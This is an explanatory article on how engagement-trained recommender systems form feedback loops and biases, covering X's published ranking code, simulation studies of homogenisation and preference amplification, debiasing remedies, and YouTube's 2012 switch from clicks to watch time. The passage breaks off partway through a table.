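# Feedback loops and bias in recommender systems: how models trained on engagement and sales misread content and change behaviour

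## How a recommender learns from behaviour

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video, the adverts beside an article or the products at the top of a shop's results. The early commercial systems, in the late 1990s, looked for items that resembled what a person already liked, or for other people with similar tastes. Most systems now use records of past behaviour to predict how likely a person is to click, watch, answer or buy each item, and they place the most likely items first. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, date the change to prediction to the "Netflix Prize era", 2006 to 2010, named after a public contest in predicting film ratings.

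The industry calls the recorded actions engagement. A conversion is the particular action an advertiser or shop wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. These records are appealing largely because they cost almost nothing to collect. But people can react only to what the system shows them, so its recommendations help produce the behaviour on which it bases the next ones. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

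### One request, step by step

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a single post through the version released in 2025. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows. The system finds the rest, from accounts the person doesn't follow, using models of their interests and past interactions. This retrieval step has to be quick and fairly crude because scoring every post on the platform at every visit would take far too much computing.

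Simple rules then discard duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and anything the viewer has already seen. Other services attach facts, called features, to each remaining post, such as whether its author has a paid badge and how closely it matches the viewer's interests. A ranking model uses these features to estimate 15 probabilities for each post, one for each kind of reaction, such as a like, reply or repost. The system combines the probabilities into a single score and adjusts it. For instance, with the default settings in the code, a reply by someone the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75 of its score, or about 56 per cent. Further filters can remove posts labelled as spam or gore, and a last step adds adverts and suggested accounts.

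As a person scrolls, the recommender logs which posts it displayed, the position of each, and how the person responded. This log supplies the training data for the next version of the model. Each entry pairs the features of a displayed post with an outcome. Few people scroll through 1,700 posts, and the log contains no outcomes for candidates that were never displayed.

### Vectors learned from shared behaviour

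Retrieval and ranking both depend on some measure of how well a person and an item match. The usual device is the embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for a user or an item. In the classic version, matrix factorisation, each user u has a vector pᵤ and each item i a vector qᵢ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted match is their inner product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

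s(u,i) = pᵤ · qᵢ

These numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, a user has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and a new video has (0.2, 0.1), which gives a score of 0.19. The user watches to the end, which the log records as a 1, so the prediction was too low by 0.81. Training moves the video's vector a small step in the direction of the user's, in proportion to that error. With a step size of 0.1, the video's vector becomes roughly (0.27, 0.11) and the score rises to 0.26. (Training also adjusts the user's vector, which this example leaves out.) The video's new vector raises the score for a second user too, at (0.8, 0), from 0.16 to 0.22, even though that user has never seen the video.

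After many millions of such steps, items that the same people watched end up close together. Nothing in the training refers to genre, even if one of the dimensions appears to separate comedy from drama. A video's position depends on who watched it, so an unusual audience will give it an unusual position.

Newer systems compute the vectors with two neural networks, one for users and one for items, which can also use text, device or time of day. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this "two-tower" design as the current standard for retrieval, because a computer can quickly search for the item vectors nearest to a user's. The design also gives a new item a starting vector before anyone has reacted to it. X says its 2026 feed goes further and replaces all hand-engineered features with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots.

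### A score whose weights people choose

Most feeds turn the predicted reactions into a ranking with a weighted sum:

score(u,i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u,i)

Here P(a | u,i) is the estimated probability that user u will take action a on item i, and wₐ is the weight of that action. The sum runs over all the actions the model predicts, and unwelcome ones such as reports have negative weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It describes a sum like this as the typical core of a feed, often with hundreds of further terms and exceptions.

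The model learns the probabilities from the log, but people at the company decide how much weight to give a reply. That decision can matter more than anything the model has learned. In the following invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a report has a weight of −200, and only the weight of a reply changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 2.5 |
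|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.130 | 0.105 |
| Political provocation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

With the higher weight, the provocative post scores well above the photograph. Halving the weight puts the photograph first, even though the viewer, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

Such weights multiply the probabilities that one viewer will like or report an item, so they don't show how many actual likes one actual report cancels. When X published its working weights in August 2026, readers began to make that calculation, and the developers added a correction the next day, as Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian trade press in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score.

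Many companies want the weights that keep people coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for finding them. Experiments would have to be numerous, large and long. Past data are easier to get, but they mix up the effect of the weights with differences between users. Tests before a launch typically last a week or two, and the long-run effect may be the opposite of what they show. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. Those users were more active than the rest after a month but less active after two years. Companies therefore set weights partly by guesswork and revise them often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted that Twitter had already updated its weights once since publishing them in 2023.

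A new post has no reactions for the model to use. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* explains that Twitter's model instead estimated the probabilities from the author, the author's network, the text and any early engagement. A new post's first score therefore depends largely on its resemblance to older posts.

### Proxy labels and three kinds of error

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. A company would like to know whether a person found an item interesting or useful, but it can measure only a proxy for this, such as a click, which then serves as the label. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) generalise this in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Each person has some quality θ, such as a real interest in a subject, but the system has access only to features x and outcomes y, which are "imperfect proxies" for θ.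 The gap between a proxy and what it stands for can also do harm outside social media. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) describes a widely used American algorithm that treated the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their medical need. As a result, fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

Every familiar signal has this kind of gap. People click on a headline and regret it. A reply may express thanks or anger, and a purchase may be a gift for someone whose tastes the buyer does not share. Even a like is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues note that someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress.

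The word "misclassification" covers several kinds of mistake. A recommender can be wrong about what an item is, as when a filter labels an honest post as spam. X's 2025 code acts on labels such as "spam" and "low quality" that a language model assigns, but it does not define either one, so Bekavac and Mayer could not check how often the labels are wrong.

A recommender can also be wrong about whom an item suits. If a cookery video's first viewers all arrive from a football forum, its vector moves towards those of football fans, and the system offers it to more of them. The error is in a score, even though the video's category labels are all correct.

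The system may also be wrong about whether the user wanted the item, even when its prediction is accurate. For example, a model may predict that a person will reply to a post, and the person does reply, but angrily and wishing the post had never appeared. More data and a better model would not remove this error, because the model can only measure whether the person replied, and it predicted that correctly.

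Each mistake takes different evidence to detect. Someone has to look at the item to find a false label, and show it to other people to find a wrong audience. The only direct way to learn that an item is unwanted is to ask users, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about single items. Because answers are scarce, companies train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a weak correlation, around 0.2, between predicted and actual answers. Still, surveys go to a random sample of users and posts, whereas a small minority of users produces most clicks and likes.

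### What the log leaves out

Exposure bias is the distortion that arises because users can react only to items the system has shown them. A customer may not have bought a novel because she dislikes the author or because the shop never displayed it to her, and the sales log looks the same either way. The bias can also mislead researchers. Cunningham and colleagues warn against judging the link between quality and engagement from the posts that people saw. If a feed ranks by both, it shows a poor post only when the post's predicted engagement is high enough to make up for its low quality, so the displayed posts are a skewed sample.

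Position bias is the tendency to choose an item because of its position on the page. If a search engine swaps its first and fourth results, some users who would have clicked the old first result will click the new one instead.

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend already popular items more than their quality or fit warrants. If one of two equally good songs lands on a popular playlist in its first week, it gets plays that raise its predicted score, and the higher score brings it more plays. Better prediction would not entirely fix this. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that attention is concentrated at the top of any list, so a tiny difference in score can mean a large difference in audience even if both scores are exactly right.

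### Five types of feedback loop

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the loops by what the decision changes. They applied the scheme to a platform that recommends one kind of item to people with different levels of interest in it.

The sampling loop changes who uses the system. Users who get poor recommendations leave, and newcomers tend to resemble those who stayed, so the log covers an increasingly uniform group. Those who left no longer produce the data that could correct this.

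In the individual loop, recommendations change the person. Somebody who is steadily shown political videos becomes more interested in politics, which changes θ itself.

In a feature loop, by contrast, the recommendation changes the system's record of the person, whether or not the person's tastes change. If one feature is the share of recommended cookery videos that a user has clicked, each new cookery recommendation alters that share. Time spent on a topic works the same way, because it depends on how much of that topic the system offered.

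In the model loop, only recommended items produce new training examples, so the model improves on the items it already recommends but not on others. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, add that the data a company uses to test its model can have the same gap, which inflates the model's test scores. Testing in published research is not much better. They cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on past data without updating the model.

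Finally, in the outcome loop, the recommendation changes the user's reaction. In Pagan and colleagues' example, recommending an item raises the probability of a click by 20 per cent and withholding it lowers the probability by as much, but the user's interest does not change. The model trains on these inflated clicks, so it may keep recommending the kinds of items that the user clicked on only because they were recommended.

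The outcome loop and the individual loop are hard to tell apart in practice, because in both, clicks on a topic rise after the system recommends more of it. In the individual loop the platform has changed the user's taste, while in the outcome loop it has only changed which items were easy to find. A click log cannot show which has happened, and the two call for different judgements of the platform's conduct.

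Several feedback loops can run at once, and not all of them do harm. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a feature loop corrected an early underestimate of one group's interest. They call a loop adversarial when the people affected by a decision respond to it strategically. For example, creators move towards formats that earn reactions, and some buy early engagement because it brings exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues see this as the reason for click farms, businesses that sell fake engagement.

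### Why reach can swing suddenly

An item's audience can shrink or grow sharply even when the item itself doesn't change. One possible cause is a changed weight. In the example of the photograph and the provocation, changing one weight reversed their order. On a real platform, the same change would reverse the order of every pair of posts with a similar balance of likes and replies.

A missing or broken input can also change rankings abruptly. If the service that supplies one of a model's features fails, the system may fill the gap with a default value such as zero, and the model will rank on that value as though it were true. A wrong label can have an equally abrupt effect on a single author. Antipov describes filters in X's code that leave a labelled post visible to the author's followers but withhold it from strangers, so followers keep reacting while the post stops reaching new people.

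The company may also have replaced the model. Two models with the same purpose and training data will still score many items differently, so a replacement raises some items and lowers others even when it is better on average. In X's 2025 code, a model called Navi scored posts by default and another, Phoenix, was switched off. The code X published in August 2026 runs on Phoenix.

The remaining cause needs no intervention and no fault. A small early difference can grow because the loop enlarges it. De Pasquale and colleagues give a toy model in which xₜ is a user's interest in a topic at step t, between 0 and 1, and rₜ is the recommendation:

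xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αrₜ

The system recommends the topic (rₜ = 1) whenever interest is above 0.5, and otherwise recommends its opposite (rₜ = 0). The number α measures how strongly recommendations shift people's interest. If α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten steps, even though the rule stays the same and the initial gap was too small for any survey to detect. The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that people drift towards whatever they see and engage only with what they agree with, and De Pasquale and colleagues concede that people also engage with what offends them. But popularity can build in the same way, with early likes in place of early interest, and when the loop runs quickly, the result looks like a sudden jump from outside.

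Some swings begin outside the system. A pandemic or a holiday changes what people want, and a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes unreliable. Researchers call such changes over time "drift", whether they occur in the data or in the model's own behaviour.

### Which audits can tell the causes apart

An audit is a systematic outside test of a system's outputs or, more rarely, its code. Bekavac and Mayer list five methods. Researchers can scrape pages, run "sock puppets" (test accounts with scripted behaviour), run "carrier puppets" (test accounts whose actions also reach real people, as when researchers buy actual adverts), crowdsource data from volunteers, or read the code. The first four observe outputs, and Bekavac and Mayer stress that such methods can establish that a system behaves in some way but not why. A 2025 review of 176 auditing studies found only one that inspected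 source code, and that study did not examine a recommender.

Outside observers can still narrow down the possible causes. If repeated scrapes show thousands of unrelated items moving on the same day, the cause is likely platform-wide, whether a weight, a model or an input. If one item moves alone, that suggests a label or the feedback loop. Sock puppets, which are accounts set up to behave identically every time, add some control because changes in their feeds cannot come from changes in their own habits. Those changes may still come from what other people are posting, so auditors like to compare against a baseline, often a chronological feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. An item's amplification is the extra exposure it gets from ranking compared with that baseline. Platforms can measure this far better than outsiders. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several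 have kept randomly chosen users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, but this tests the entire ranking at once and cannot isolate the effect of one weight.

An auditor needs both the code and its settings to tell a changed weight from a replaced model. X's 2025 release had 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 because the real values were stored elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which mechanisms existed but not how strongly they acted. They also found three abandoned pipelines from 2023 still in the files, which an auditor could mistake for mechanisms that X still ran. The August 2026 release includes weights, so comparing it with later releases could reveal a change if the published code is the code in use, which outsiders cannot confirm.

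A broken input is even harder to find, because the code may be correct while the data fail to arrive. Proof usually has to come from the company's internal logs or an admission. Wrong labels are a partial exception. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays a TechCrunch report on a tool that lets some X users download summary statistics on the labels applied to their account and posts over the past month.

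A single history cannot prove that the loop enlarged a small early difference, because nobody knows what would have happened if the first few clicks had gone the other way. Researchers have to run the process more than once, either in a simulation with many repeated starts or in an experiment that gives a random selection of items a slight push and then follows them alongside the items that got none.

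## What simulations show when a recommender retrains on its own results

Suppose a shop shows each visitor one of two products, A or B. Both have a true click rate of 0.15, but the shop can estimate the rates only from its log. After 20 showings each, A has four clicks and B has two, so the shop's estimates are 0.20 and 0.10. A gap like this is common, since an item with a true rate of 0.15 gets two clicks or fewer in 20 showings about 40 per cent of the time.

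A system that always shows the item with the higher estimate will now show only A. As more visitors come, A's estimate settles near its true value of 0.15, which is still above B's estimate of 0.10. B therefore gets no more showings, and its estimate stays wrong however much data the system collects, because all the new data is about A. A's estimate could still fall below B's through bad luck, but that would take about 21 showings in a row without a click, which has a probability of about 3 per cent. This is about the simplest form of the model loop described earlier.

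A little random exploration corrects the error. If the system picks a product at random on one visit in ten, B appears on at least 5 per cent of visits. After 500 more showings, B will have about 75 more clicks, which brings its estimated click rate to 77/520, or 0.148.

The number of clicks lost to exploration depends on B's true rate, which the shop can't know in advance. If B is as good as A, exploration loses no clicks. If B's true rate is only 0.05, each showing of B loses a tenth of a click on average, and 10,000 visits yield about 1,450 clicks instead of 1,500. But if B's true rate is 0.20, better than A's, a system that never explores loses about 500 clicks over the same 10,000 visits, and the shop would never notice the loss. Exploration would reveal that B is better after roughly 440 visits, if clicks arrive at their average rates.

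### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, tried several recommenders on communities of 100 simulated users. Each user gets a fixed utility, between 0 and 1, from each item. This depends on how well the user's tastes match the item's attributes along 20 dimensions. Users can judge most of this utility before they choose (98 per cent on average), but they also favour items near the top of the list. They pick the item with the highest value of

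n^(−0.8) × known utility

where n is the item's position. The item in second place therefore counts for 57 per cent of what it would in first place, and the item in tenth place for 16 per cent. At every step ten new items arrive, and each user takes exactly one item that they have not had before.

Chaney and her co-authors compared six ways of ordering the items. Four are simple versions of real methods: overall popularity, matching an item's tags to a user's interests, following the choices of a user's social contacts, and matrix factorisation. The other two, included for comparison, are a random order and an "ideal" order based on the true utilities, which no real system could produce. In one set of runs, they trained each recommender once, halfway through. In another, they retrained it at every step after the first ten, using all the choices made so far.

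Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between two users' choices with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users have chosen divided by the number that either has chosen. Two people with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should end up with similar items. The researchers therefore paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar, and checked how far the pair's overlap exceeded what it would be under the ideal order.

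With a single round of training, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back. With repeated training, every method except random ordering pushed similarity above the ideal level. The excess grew with each round, without a corresponding gain in utility. In a separate comparison of randomly paired users, popularity ranking had the strongest effect and tag matching the weakest. Not all users lost utility. Those who did worst compared with the ideal order tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. People with unusual tastes probably lose out, because a vector with few dimensions describes them poorly.

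Nobody's taste changes in this simulation, so the growing similarity comes entirely from which items were easy to find.

### When exposure changes the taste

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made the opposite assumption. Their paper, from the AI company DeepMind, represents a user's interest in item a at time t by a number μₜ(a), which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. In their simulation the probability of a click is

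φ(μ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

so an interest of 0 means a click half the time. Whenever the system shows the item, the user's interest moves by a small amount δ(a):

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) if the user clicks

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a) if the user does not click

The average change in interest per showing is therefore δ(a) × (2φ(μ) − 1). When δ is positive, each showing on average raises the interest of a user who already likes the item and lowers the interest of one who dislikes it. With δ = 0.01 and an interest of 1, for example, the click probability is 0.73 and each showing adds 0.0046 on average. The average change is larger the further the user is from indifference.

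Jiang and colleagues call interest "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. They measure the distance over all items together:

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

Interest is weakly degenerate if this distance exceeds every bound at some time, even if it shrinks afterwards (lim sup = ∞). It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above every bound (lim = ∞). Each definition requires its condition to hold with probability 1.

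Their theorems show that this happens under very mild conditions. Suppose the system keeps showing an item for ever. Weak degeneracy follows, given a technical continuity condition, if there is a threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each step is limited in size and interest far from zero moves further away by at least some fixed amount on average.

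A linear version without chance shows when interest stays bounded. If μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, then for any k other than 0

μₜ = (μ₀ + b/k)(1 + k)ᵗ − b/k

With b = 0 and a starting interest of 0.2, the click probability is 0.55. After 50 showings, if k = 0.05, interest reaches 2.29 and the click probability rises to 0.91. If k = −0.05, interest falls to 0.02 and the user is close to indifferent. Interest diverges for any positive k and converges for any k between −2 and 0. The recommender does the same thing in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from how people respond to repetition.

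If people do respond in the harmful way, the recommender's design determines how fast their interests become extreme. In a simulation with 100 items, the system showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. Interests became extreme fastest under a system that knew which items would grow on the user most quickly. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly was second, followed by two standard learning algorithms that explore, and random selection was slowest. Under every system except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Better prediction made the problem worse because an accurate system doesn't show items that the user might ignore.

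Exploration had mixed effects. Adding a little noise to the system with exact knowledge sped up the process, because the system sometimes recommended, by chance, an item that grew on the user faster than the existing favourites. Adding more noise slowed the process down again. The exploration that rescued product B can therefore also help a system find the items most likely to change a person's taste.

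The most reliable protection was a steady supply of new items. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, the system can cap how often it shows any one item, which stops the user's interest in it from growing without limit. But the two systems with perfect knowledge kept showing the same items instead of new ones at every growth rate tested. A steady supply is also hard to maintain when an "item" is a whole category, as the model allows. A news site can't keep inventing subjects as interesting as football, even though it can always publish new football stories.

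### Preference amplification in matrix factorisation

Jiang's model treats items as unrelated, so a click on one cooking video carries no information about the next. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook (2021) objected that this leaves out the central idea of recommending by shared behaviour, and that the model has no systematic rule for choosing what to show. Their model uses matrix factorisation and scores each item as s = u · x, where u is the user's vector and x is the item's fixed vector. The predicted probability of a positive reaction is σ(s), where σ is the same S-shaped function as φ above. The system picks each item with a probability proportional to e^(βs), so when β is high it nearly always picks the top scorers.

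The user's true probability of reacting positively differs a little from the prediction:

π(x) = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed, and α is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. People become somewhat more favourable to items with a positive score and less favourable to those with a negative one. The effect is weak for scores near zero and for very high or very low scores, where opinions are already firm. For example, with s = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 0.62 probability of a positive reaction, but the true probability is 0.79. The system then records more positive reactions than it predicted and raises the score, which changes the user's true probability again.

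Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items vary along every dimension, the system and the user can be in balance only when the user's vector is zero, meaning the user has no preferences. From any other starting point, the vector gets longer with every update. In simulations with films, songs and invented items, predicted probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on the items that had best matched the user's first vector. This result follows fairly directly from the assumption, because in this model the true probability always lies beyond the predicted one, in whichever direction the prediction leans, so the system's predictions can never match it.

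In the simulations, a user with an initial leaning towards objectionable content received more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1 per cent of items. Ordinary items that resembled it led the recommender to it. A platform therefore can't rely on the rarity of such content to protect the people most inclined to watch it.

Facebook tried a remedy on users of its video recommender for whom borderline nudity, which broke no rules, made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. The system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and kept the normal ranking for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. This is good evidence that the remedy works but weak evidence for the theory,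 because the experiment did not measure users' taste, and lower scores would reduce exposure whether or not taste had changed.

### More varied customers, fewer products

A recommender can make each person's purchases more varied while total sales become more concentrated, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. For example, ten customers might each buy a favourite product six times and four other products once each, with no overlap between customers, so the shop sells 50 different products. If a recommender then led every customer to buy the same five bestsellers twice each, each customer's purchases would be more evenly spread, but the shop would sell only five different products.

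*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a recommender retrains on its own results. It uses the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, with products grouped into 1,561 categories. Simulated customers choose from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. The recommender retrains every month for two simulated years. The paper measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all purchases. In the invented shop, each customer's Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0.

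As the adoption rate rose from none to full, the average customer's Gini fell by 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the algorithm, but light buyers hardly changed. For most algorithms the Gini of total sales rose, by up to 28 per cent. The worst case was LightGCN, a method based on the network of customers and purchases, which recommended the 20 most popular categories to everyone. It also raised the average similarity between customers by 110 per cent. NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation, was the most accurate method in the test and lowered similarity by as much as 33 per cent. At full adoption, it left total sales about as concentrated as they were with no recommendations.

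These results differ from the older simulations in two ways. Chaney and colleagues found that every method except random ordering made users too similar, whereas here the algorithm determines whether users become more or less similar. In Jiang's simulation, more accurate systems narrowed people's interests faster, but here the most accurate one gave the most varied baskets. Part of the difference arises because Chaney's baseline is a perfect recommender, while Barlacchi's is a world in which nobody follows recommendations. A recommender can easily produce less variety than a perfect one but more than people's own habits would.

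A few months later, much the same team revised its conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They added listening histories from the music service Last.fm and followed each simulated community over time, whereas the earlier paper had mainly compared end results. In the end results, greater adoption again went with more even consumption by individuals, and with one algorithm the Gini of total Amazon sales rose from 0.71 to 0.95. But when they held the adoption rate fixed, individual consumption became less even over the 24 months, with every algorithm and on both datasets. They concluded that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

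In the simulation, consumption narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody was following the recommender. Some of the decline must therefore come from how the simulated people choose for themselves. Forty per cent of the options they consider are items they have often chosen before, which may be enough to reinforce their habits. At any given time, people with higher adoption rates generally still had more even consumption. In this simulation, the recommender seems to give people a more varied start without stopping a decline that would happen anyway.

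The measure covers only items that a person has already consumed at least once, so someone who plays two artists equally often scores the same as someone who plays twenty equally often. For example, Barlacchi and colleagues found that one algorithm on Last.fm led people to divide their listening more evenly among artists they already played, without leading them to new ones.

Findings on total demand are more consistent. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, retrained eight personalised algorithms 50 times on four datasets of films, music and product reviews. Almost all of them spread recommendations less evenly over time, the exception again being NeuMF on the smallest dataset. The average popularity of recommended items also grew much faster than it would have under random recommendation, which is a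 sign of popularity bias. The simulated users chose at random from their list of 30, so the concentration came from which items the algorithms put on the lists, not from users' tastes or the order of the items.

The same algorithm can have different effects from one study to the next. Mult-VAE, another neural method, was among those that spread recommendations most widely in Holzleitner's tests, but on Amazon purchases it was one of the two that made customers most alike. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a company could not safely choose an algorithm for its shop based on tests with film ratings.

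### Exploration, weighting and re-ranking

Random exploration is wasteful because it spends as many showings on items the system already knows well as on items it hardly knows. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms direct it better by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, an item's score is

click rate so far + √(2 ln f(t) / T)

where T is the number of times the system has shown the item, t is the number of steps so far, and f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)². In the shop example, treating each showing as a step, both products start with 20 showings and a bonus of 0.79, so A leads by 0.99 to 0.89. After about six more showings of A, its bonus has dropped to 0.71 while B's has crept up to 0.81. B now has the higher score and gets another chance.

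Inverse propensity weighting corrects the training data for exposure bias without changing the recommendations themselves. The propensity is the probability that the system would show a given item to a given person. The method divides each logged outcome by this probability, so a click counts for more if it comes from someone who was unlikely to see the item. Suppose a cookery video could go to 1,000 cookery fans, who click 30 per cent of the time, and 1,000 other people, who click 5 per cent of the time.

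| Group | Chance of seeing the video | Showings | Clicks | Clicks ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery fans | 0.8 | 800 | 240 | 300 |
| Others | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | | 900 | 245 | 350 |

The raw click rate is 245/900, or 27 per cent. The weighted estimate is 350/2,000, or 17.5 per cent, which is the true average for all 2,000 people.

Weighting magnifies chance variation. Each click from the second group counts as ten, so if eight of those people had happened to click instead of five, the estimate for the group would have risen from 50 to 80. If the system never shows the video to the second group, there are no clicks to weight. The same is true of product B, so weighting needs some exploration. Weighting also can't undo a change in taste, because it corrects for who saw an item, not for how seeing it affected them.

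Chaney and colleagues tried weighting in their simulated communities and found that under repeated training it could both raise utility and reduce excess similarity. They call this a preliminary exploration and report no figures. They also advise platforms to log what the recommender was doing alongside what users did, because nobody can work out propensities afterwards without these records.

A third approach puts a diversity constraint on the finished list. Holzleitner and colleagues tested two such methods. xQuAD moves less popular items up the list, while calibration matches the list's mix of popular and obscure items to the user's history. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how far each method may depart from the predicted order. On a dense set of film ratings, the reduction in popularity bias lasted through all 50 rounds of retraining, but only weights of 0.6 or 0.8 made a notable difference.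 On a sparse set of product reviews, even these weights sometimes had little effect.

Few remedies are tested over repeated rounds of training. Stoecker and colleagues searched for studies that had done this, in a simulation or on live users, and found 24 among 347 records. Of those 24, 22 concerned recommender systems. Many of the 347 records were about other topics, so 24 out of 347 is not the share of remedies tested this way. The survey mentioned earlier is a better guide, and most of the studies it covered never updated the model.

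Fourteen of the 24 relied on simulation alone, and 13 measured only performance, such as click rates, which can improve without any reduction in bias. The review also cites a simulation in which remedies that worked at first failed in the long run. Chaney and colleagues point out that testing on past data favours recommenders similar to the one in use when the data was gathered. MovieLens, a popular source of test data, comes from a film site that bases its recommendations on users' shared behaviour, so methods of that type are likely to score well on it.

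### The assumed user

The simulated users in these studies follow rules that researchers wrote. Chaney's users have fixed tastes and trust the top of the list, Jiang's users have tastes that change a little each time they are shown an item, and Holzleitner's users pick at random. Much of the outcome depends on these rules. In Jiang's linear model, for example, the two values of k led to different results.

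Simulations are still useful for testing whether an explanation is coherent. Chaney's simulation shows that a community can grow more uniform without anyone's taste changing. But simulations can't establish the size of an effect among real people, or even its direction when that depends on an assumed number. The field experiments discussed later give more direct evidence.

The simulations also leave out important user behaviour. Barlacchi and colleagues note that their simulated shoppers ignore prices, have no brand loyalty and do not seek novelty. Holzleitner's simulated users can't switch recommenders when they are unhappy with the results. In all these simulations, bored users keep choosing items, whereas real users may close the app.

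Fitting the rules to real behaviour would help only partly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a person's interest directly, so a researcher estimating k would have to rely on a proxy such as clicks, with the gaps described earlier.

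## YouTube: videos grouped by who watches them

YouTube's engineers, too, have to choose which recorded behaviour will stand in for a viewer's interest. In 2012 they changed that choice.

### From clicks to watch time

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team cared most about the number of views. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, they trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views surged. Then they noticed that people often switched quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones. In March 2012 YouTube changed the objective to watch time. The videos stayed the same, but daily views fell by about 20 per cent in one day, according to VideoNuze.

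YouTube explained in a post for creators that its suggestions had favoured videos that attracted clicks, for instance with suggestive thumbnails, even if people soon stopped watching. YouTube now favoured videos that lengthened the viewer's whole visit, including time spent on later videos. Some creators had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to gain more minutes of viewing. YouTube advised against both.

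The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and reported that viewing time rose immediately after the change. But a system built to increase viewing time should increase it whether or not people are happier.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a later version of the system, in which one neural network picks candidate videos and a second ranks them. The second is trained with logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether someone clicks on a displayed video. Each display normally counts once in training. The blogger srome explains in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* that YouTube changed this so that a display that led to a click counts in proportion to the time the person then spent watching, while a display without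 a click still counts once.

To see the effect, take N displays that look identical to the model. Suppose k of them led to clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. Training looks for the probability p that maximises

(T₁ + … + Tₖ) × ln p + (N − k) × ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The left side is the learned odds of a click. If clicks are rare, N − k is almost N, so the right side is almost the total watch time divided by the number of displays. The odds therefore approximate the expected watch time per display. Here are two invented videos, each displayed 1,000 times:

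| Video | Clicks | Average minutes watched per click | Minutes per display | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 60 | 1 | 0.060 | 60/940 = 0.064 |
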